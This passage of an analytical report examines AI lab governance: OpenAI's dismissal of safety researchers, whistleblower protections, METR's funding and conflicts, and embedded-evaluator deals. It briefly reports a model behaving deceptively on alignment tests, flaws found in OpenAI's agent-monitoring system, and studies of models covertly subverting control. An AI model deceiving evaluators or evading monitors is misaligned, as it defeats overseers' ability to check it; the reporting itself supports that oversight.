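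OpenAI hasn't said what the information was, who received it or which rule each person broke. METR declined to comment. Rumours inside the company concerned a memo to the board, but the researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. Mowshowitz, who largely sympathises with the researchers, accepts that a company with good reasons for firing someone may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping those reasons private.

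Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule, and a company can choose to enforce that rule only against people who have become inconvenient. To find out whether this happened, we would need records that only OpenAI has, showing how it treated employees who made similar mistakes but had never criticised it.

Some evidence suggests that the researchers did not lose their jobs for their opinions alone. OpenAI had tolerated their posts, and it could have dismissed many other critics, since 394 of its employees had signed July's petition for pacing AI development. It was also listening to some warnings. Days before news of the dismissals, it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said at the time that the model had done badly on alignment tests and behaved more deceptively, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David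 Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

If Korbak and Balesni have described their dismissals accurately, the company tolerated public opinions and internal warnings much better than conversations with outsiders who could check them. This restriction is narrower than a ban on criticism, but it could matter more, because METR can learn far more from an employee who explains what the company's records mean than from one who expresses general unhappiness.

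Even if the dismissals were justified, they could also discourage OpenAI's other staff from talking to METR. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can't tell which ones are still safe, and the simplest precaution is to avoid METR altogether. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened. METR is one of four outside groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. The groups' access appears much narrower than the company's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

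OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over confidentiality before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the team, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action had led to his dismissal, and Mowshowitz thinks this explanation made the company look worse. If so, OpenAI had a reason to explain less when it dismissed the three researchers, whatever they had done.

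### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google had a similar dispute in 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat prejudices in their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

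Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru's managers also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company's efforts on diversity. Early in 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. AI research groups protested in an open letter, according to Fast Company Middle East.

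Google, like OpenAI, said an employee had broken a rule about information, while the employee's supporters said the company was punishing criticism. Outsiders could judge Google's case better because the disputed paper came out in 2021 and anyone could read it. Google's attempt to control the paper failed, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers, but the company still lost the two people who had led its team of internal critics.

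Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which a company sets up a team to study the harm its products do, then loses interest and cuts the team's resources. Some of the staff speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation while declaring that everyone is now responsible for its work. On this account, staff tend to speak out after their team has already lost much of its influence inside the company.

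### Leaving in public

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining rather than safety, so he was helping to build the models he came to fear. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before their shares vested, or became theirs. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios, according to Mint.

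If he had stayed two more months, he would have been within weeks of Anthropic's stock market listing, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company's technology to raise the price of his shares. But he gave up shares he didn't yet own, so his resignation is weak evidence of what a colleague with several million dollars in vested shares would do.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because he was publicly accusing the company and had no obvious reason to protect it. But he had been a pretraining researcher there for only four months, and may have known little about how the company decides on a release. He feared that pressure to win would eventually lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our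 lives* (2026) that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its agreements with the American military, after raising concerns about them inside the company. In a public explanation of his resignation, he said Google had broken its own ethical commitments by licensing technology to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to NDTV Profit, Google replied that keeping users safe remained its top priority. That reply didn't address his complaint about the missing restrictions.

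Turner first tried to change his employer by speaking up, and left when that failed. After leaving, he gave a written statement to a Senate hearing on rogue AI, asking for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting and legal liability for developers.

David Robinson had far more inside knowledge of safety decisions than Coxon. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped to draft the company's safety framework. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that he had quit because the company's culture was broken. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

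Robinson's public criticism came when he left, as we'd expect if employment had kept him quiet. But he cited the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents as evidence, so he may have changed his mind that summer. Documents from his years at the company could help settle this if they showed him making the same argument internally.

Researchers can leave a developer more easily when someone else will pay for similar work. Rishub Jain left his safety job at Google DeepMind in May 2026 and co-founded a nonprofit that studies how people and AI can oversee AI together. He had first expected to work alone with a small grant for expenses, but the nonprofit has raised $6.5 million, partly from Coefficient Giving. Philanthropy can also strengthen the position of researchers who stay at a developer, because their managers know they could do similar work elsewhere.

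### The price of speaking after leaving

Until 2024, OpenAI could also restrict people who had already left. Vox reported in May of that year that departing employees faced a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. If they refused to sign, they could lose all their vested shares, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

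Suppose a researcher resigned with $2 million in vested shares. Refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could cost them all of it, even though they had already earned it. Outsiders who heard no criticism couldn't tell whether the researcher had none or had signed the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign, but few people can afford that risk.

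After the report, OpenAI said it had cancelled the terms for all current and former employees and changed its exit documents. It also said its whistleblower policy protected employees who took concerns to any government agency. But in July 2024 whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of using illegally restrictive agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley asked to see the agreements, and OpenAI had not supplied them by the start of August, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Schatz's office asked in a letter whether OpenAI followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on its own suppliers.

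Ending non-disparagement helped critics. Robinson could hardly have written as he did under the old terms without risking his shares. But the change came only after journalists had exposed the practice, and former employees are still bound by confidentiality. They may now call OpenAI reckless but still be unable to publish the test results that would persuade a sceptic.

### Critics who stay, and people who say nothing

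Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction was a reply to Coxon, written the day after Coxon resigned. Hubinger, who was still Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. A company that wanted its safety staff to reassure the public would probably not have chosen those words, so the reply is good evidence against any general rule of silence at Anthropic.

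Hubinger's example is weaker evidence that staff can criticise the company's conduct. Coxon had accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger said he believed it was trying its best. Anthropic's leaders say that AI is dangerous, so an employee who agrees is not contradicting them. A harder test would be a current employee publicly calling a particular release a mistake. Hubinger is also senior and would be difficult to replace, so a junior researcher might reasonably doubt that they had the same freedom.

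Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, interviewed current and former employees of AI developers about whether AI could cause human extinction. Most of the interviewees were former employees. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current employees, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Former employees may also have more time for interviews.

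The public hears disproportionately from people who have left or who are too valuable to dismiss. Six critics could be all the worried researchers at a company or a small fraction of them, so outsiders can't tell from public statements alone how many employees hold back, or why. Those statements can also make a company look less responsive than it is, because warnings that managers quietly act on rarely make the news.

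Speaking out seems to have become easier over time, at least for employees who do it as a group. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Two years later, nearly 400 of OpenAI's staff signed the petition on pacing. But signing a request to the government alongside hundreds of colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive carries much less risk than complaining about one's own manager.

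Google DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union, partly to ensure that the company builds its technology in line with their values. A union could give ordinary staff some of the protection that Hubinger gets from his seniority.

### What whistleblower law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Many of the dangers they feared came from legal conduct.

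California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this problem by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at AI developers. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, even if the company has done nothing illegal. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken SB 53.

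The law also limits who may receive the report. An employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't list journalists, private evaluators such as METR or the public.

Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might therefore qualify for protection under SB 53, if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial, but his conversations with METR probably would not. Coxon built models and took his warning straight to the public, so the law probably would not have protected him if he had stayed. Turner's complaint about military licences fits the definition of catastrophic risk poorly.

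The law is fairly strong for the people it does cover. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI has given the public no specifics on that point, and a court could require it to produce some.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must send monthly updates to whoever made a report. From 2027, California's attorney general has to publish a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. These summaries could give outsiders their first regular evidence about employees who reported a danger but neither resigned nor spoke in public.

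## Can outside evaluators stay independent when companies control access?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the best case for studying how dependence on access affects an evaluator. It refuses developers' money, so if it is too gentle with them, payment can't be the reason. Developers still decide which unreleased models it may examine, for how long, and how much it may publish afterwards.

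### METR's rules on money

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of leading developers.

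METR used to be less strict. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR said it would take money from developers' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, METR could have received 45% of its income from developers' staff, which would have given it good reason to worry about how they would take a harsh report. The present rule could cost METR far more in donations than it once would have, because Anthropic's employees have since become rich and promised large donations.

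METR can afford to stay independent for now. In August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income may have grown less than these figures suggest. METR needs the money largely to hire researchers whom developers would otherwise employ at very high pay.

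METR does accept free tokens from developers. Companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, so free tokens let METR use the models without paying. These tokens are probably worth little compared with the donations METR receives. OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If each of METR's 25 technical staff used as much on 250 working days, the tokens would cost a little under $4 million a year. Large evaluations might cost much more. METR could probably still pay for its own tokens if it had to, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models.

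### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It has disclosed, for example, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

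METR's staff also include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some such ties are hard to avoid, since few people learn how developers train their best models without working for one. This makes careful disclosure important, but METR's disclosures have gaps.

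METR has used a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, to report whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the people who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" on the checklist and mentioned the talks among its other disclosures. But someone who hopes to join a company has a more direct reason to please it than someone with a friend there. METR could have taken that person off the assessment or asked them to wait a year before accepting an offer.

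The checklist doesn't cover past jobs either, whereas the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team for METR, then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report didn't show his former job. Readers needed to know about it, even though his complaints about OpenAI might have made him harsher on the company.

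The most widely seen accusation is the weakest. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depended indirectly on Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, through Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which had not checked his post, reported that it had nearly five million views. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's public list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it includes pooled funds and "many others", so it can't settle the question as a complete list with amounts would.

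### What METR gives up for access

After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR asked people not to say that it had audited either model. Its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally expected its results to affect the decision to release the models. OpenAI had also not shown METR the final version of GPT-4.

The terms have improved, but METR has acknowledged that it still makes compromises. It said in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that its working relationships with companies had affected the report's design and some of its judgement calls. One compromise was a silent exit, which let a company drop out without the public knowing.

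A silent exit can mislead readers even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose five developers agree to an assessment and the two with the worst results withdraw. Readers see three fairly reassuring cases and don't know there were originally five. METR may have thought that no company would take part without this option, and three cases may well be better than none. But the option lets a company keep its own bad result from the public even if it pays METR nothing.

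Access also limits what METR's staff can say between reports. In February 2026, METR published extracts from its confidentiality rules, which allow staff to comment on developers only from public information. Staff may say that a particular safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no developer's model is close to having some ability, unless METR is speaking officially. They must also be careful about confirming that they don't have access to a model, since that can reveal information too.

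These confidentiality rules are sensible, because no company would share its secrets with people who disclose them. But the rules also keep some of the people who know most about unreleased models from discussing them freely. Academics who are free to call a developer reckless in public usually haven't seen the evidence.

It is harder to show that METR softens its conclusions to keep its access. Bak-Coleman argues that this wouldn't show up on any conflict of interest form, because the reward is a future invitation. The best available test is what METR does when it finds something a company won't like.

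### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published two reviews of how fast the company's research was accelerating. One covered Anthropic's August risk report. After reading the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

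For the other review, METR spent about 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so what it saw inside the company seems to have changed its mind. Anthropic had some reason to welcome this finding, since a prospective shareholder might be glad to hear that its research was speeding up. The finding that a safety report had understated the acceleration is better evidence of METR's independence.

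Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR set out these rights in a statement that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

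Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, writing that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

That is a serious reason, particularly for people who fear an AI race. It is also convenient for the company, because almost anything that explains why its research is going well would be useful to a rival. Only METR and Anthropic know whether the company removed more than it needed to.

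On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety framework. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's reviews may have hurried the announcement or made a different answer embarrassing. But on the day the reviews came out, McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood, so Anthropic might have said the same thing without them.

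### METR's reviews of OpenAI

METR has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

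OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had agreed to this arrangement and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

Publishing the details of a weak monitoring system could help people evade it, which is a good reason to withhold them. But that reason doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had cut anything from the summary, since confirming a cut would not help anyone evade the monitoring.

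METR's researchers had a similar experience with the report on July's break-in at Hugging Face. METR took no payment for that work. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which drew on Reuters, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, though the researchers said the main conclusions had survived.

OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than four weeks after the monitoring review came out. The bad findings therefore didn't end METR's access, though METR got less than it had asked for.

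### The promises of September 2026

The new agreement followed large promises from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He named METR as an example. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

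Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed the White House accord later that month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord gives no clear instructions on what an outside evaluator should see or publish, so a company could comply with it and still fall well short of what Amodei and Altman had promised.

Despite their pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately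 describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic then went a good way towards fulfilling its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR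 Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

McCandlish said that the acceleration study was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions didn't break the October promise. But they suggest what the next dispute will be about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. Anyone studying the pace of the company's research needs that information. If the agreed categories cover it, METR could lose much of the same evidence again.

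Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. The prospect of more freedom gives an evaluator a fairly obvious reason to be tactful in its first report.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four have narrower jobs than Amodei described in September.

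Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, and the two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who collected the terms, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

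Apollo's agreement makes a useful comparison with METR's at Anthropic, because each involves six people working inside a company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control, for agreed models and periods |
| **Contact with staff** | Employees may share information as with a colleague, with some exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
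| **Redaction** | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| **Comment on redactions** | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or technical difficulty, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

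Under the agreement's most unusual term, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety check was off for a week. Apollo would have to find a log that proves it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's claim.

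The rule protects OpenAI against an employee who is wrong, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that an evaluator can get only by working on site. Employees who aren't on the approved list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Few people are likely to try this so soon after OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers.

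The agreements also differ in who pays. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, and OpenAI says it will supply Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power they need for their tests. Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

Goodfire's position is more complicated. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, so Anthropic may own part of the company that is examining its closest rival. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join a discussion but not vote on the recommendation. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which is some evidence of its independence.

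### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and they probably do.

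Starting small is reasonable when nobody has done this before. OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful about what its staff told outsiders, because California had just sued it over what the state called 80 incidents of "loss of control". These reasons help explain why OpenAI might regret promising employee-like access, but they do little to show that it has kept the promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal what an evaluator didn't know to ask about. That is a strong objection to limiting evaluators to a list of agreed questions, because an evaluator who may examine only certain claims can find that one is false but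 will struggle to discover a problem that nobody made a claim about.

Mowshowitz was glad that the agreements existed and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners. He mainly objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and analyse incidents inside the company, and had asked to do the latter. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

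Gyges objects in principle to embedding evaluators, at Anthropic as much as at OpenAI. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Both points are right about METR's power to stop anything, but less persuasive about its power to inform, since METR told the public that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

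Evaluators have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a trusted name on its safety claims has few to choose from. On 14 October METR published terms it thought developers should accept, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced METR's access the next day. The two had already been talking for some time, but METR's willingness to state its terms publicly may have helped secure the deal.

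METR has $71 million in commitments from other donors, so it can also refuse a bad offer. A smaller group that has just hired people for the work may find refusing much harder, and a developer that METR turned down could go to that group instead. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all refused to work below the same minimum terms.

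## Does the money weaken groups that demand binding limits?

Some campaigners for binding limits want laws that require developers to test their models and publish the results. Others, such as PauseAI US, want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Funding linked to developers could strengthen the campaign for testing laws while leaving the campaign for a halt short of money.

### Who gets the grants

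In early 2026 Transformer predicted that donations from Anthropic's staff would probably go to philanthropic advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It expected little to go to PauseAI, MIRI or Evitable, a nonprofit founded by the AI professor David Krueger. It is too early to check this because most staff can't sell many of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares in February 2026, but there seems to be no public record of how much they gave away or to whom.

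Holden Karnofsky has remarked that staff could become major donors to the company's outside reviewers, which fits the prediction. If he is right, the field may gain evaluators faster than campaigners. Evaluators can still help campaigners, who can now quote METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes a more serious accusation in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She writes that in 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause. She now believes it refused to explore one to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have answered her publicly. Its main donors had invested in Anthropic, so it had a conflict of interest, but in her post she gives no evidence of the motive beyond the refusal. One reader pointed out that a funder may turn down a group that falls only slightly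 below its standard.

The funder does pay for other policy work, including advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its grants, includes $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford, $3 million for the research centre GovAI and $2.3 million for Global Shield's advocacy on global catastrophic risks. Together these grants come to about 24 times the $440,000 annual budget that Elmore projected for PauseAI US, although some may cover several years. Channeling would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief by the funder that a pause was a bad idea or that protests don't work.

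Ordinary effective altruists may like PauseAI US more than the big funders do. In a vote on the movement's online forum to decide which charities would share a donation fund, it ranked very high but narrowly missed getting a share.

Other donors have supported Elmore's group. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000. In late 2024, Elmore reported in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that the group had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. She has since listed that fund among her supporters, so some of his money has apparently reached a group that would halt Anthropic's main work. She also thinks her group's finances are healthier than those of charities that rely on one or two large funders. Refusals from Coefficient Giving may have kept the group small, but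 they also meant it had no grant from that funder to lose by attacking Anthropic.

### Setting the agenda

Companies can also weaken demands for strict laws by influencing what legislators consider reasonable. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

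Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control over information in 9, but donations and gifts in only 4. One expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Karnofsky welcomes company practices leading to law in this way, but someone who wants a halt could fairly object that regulation then starts from the companies' own practices.

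Another expert said that companies support people who already sincerely agree with them, rather than paying anyone to change their mind. Holman and Bruner modelled this process in science.

The interviews show what experts believed, not how much any law changed. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before the industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections, so donations would probably rank higher now.

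### Anthropic pays for a campaign

The best evidence that developers' money can strengthen demands for laws is Anthropic's $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation (Anthropic, 2026). The group's priorities included transparency about models, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and opposition to any federal attempt to override state laws without stronger federal safeguards.

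Journalists assumed the money would help elect candidates. In April, Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had forbidden this. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law, which bars government contractors from making political contributions. The restriction may therefore reflect legal caution more than doubts about the cause. But for two months politicians could believe that Public First Action had more money for elections than it did, and Transformer thought this had probably helped the group.

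Even restricted money can indirectly support election work. A nonprofit of this kind may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must account for less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent $20 million from Anthropic on public education, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections without breaking that rule.

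In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million on similar terms. Public First Action had already raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If nobody else gave in the three weeks between the two announcements, Anthropic had supplied about 40% of the total. Losing the company's support would hurt the group, so it might be reluctant to campaign for a law that Anthropic strongly opposed.

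Anthropic's leaders and staff can spend their own money on elections. Public First Action works with three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigning but cannot give directly to candidates. Early donors to these committees included Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 and now works on alignment at Anthropic. In one quarter, Dario Amodei gave $1 million and other employees gave $2.15 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. In April, Anthropic also set up a committee that can give to candidates of both parties, funded by voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

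Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections. Much of that money is hard to trace. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had come through Public First Action from donors it would not name. Those donors may or may not include Anthropic employees.

Working for a developer evidently didn't stop some OpenAI employees from spending part of their pay on a campaign that favoured stricter AI laws. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the campaign against him, but the OpenAI employees who gave most to politics sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

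### Rules a company can already meet

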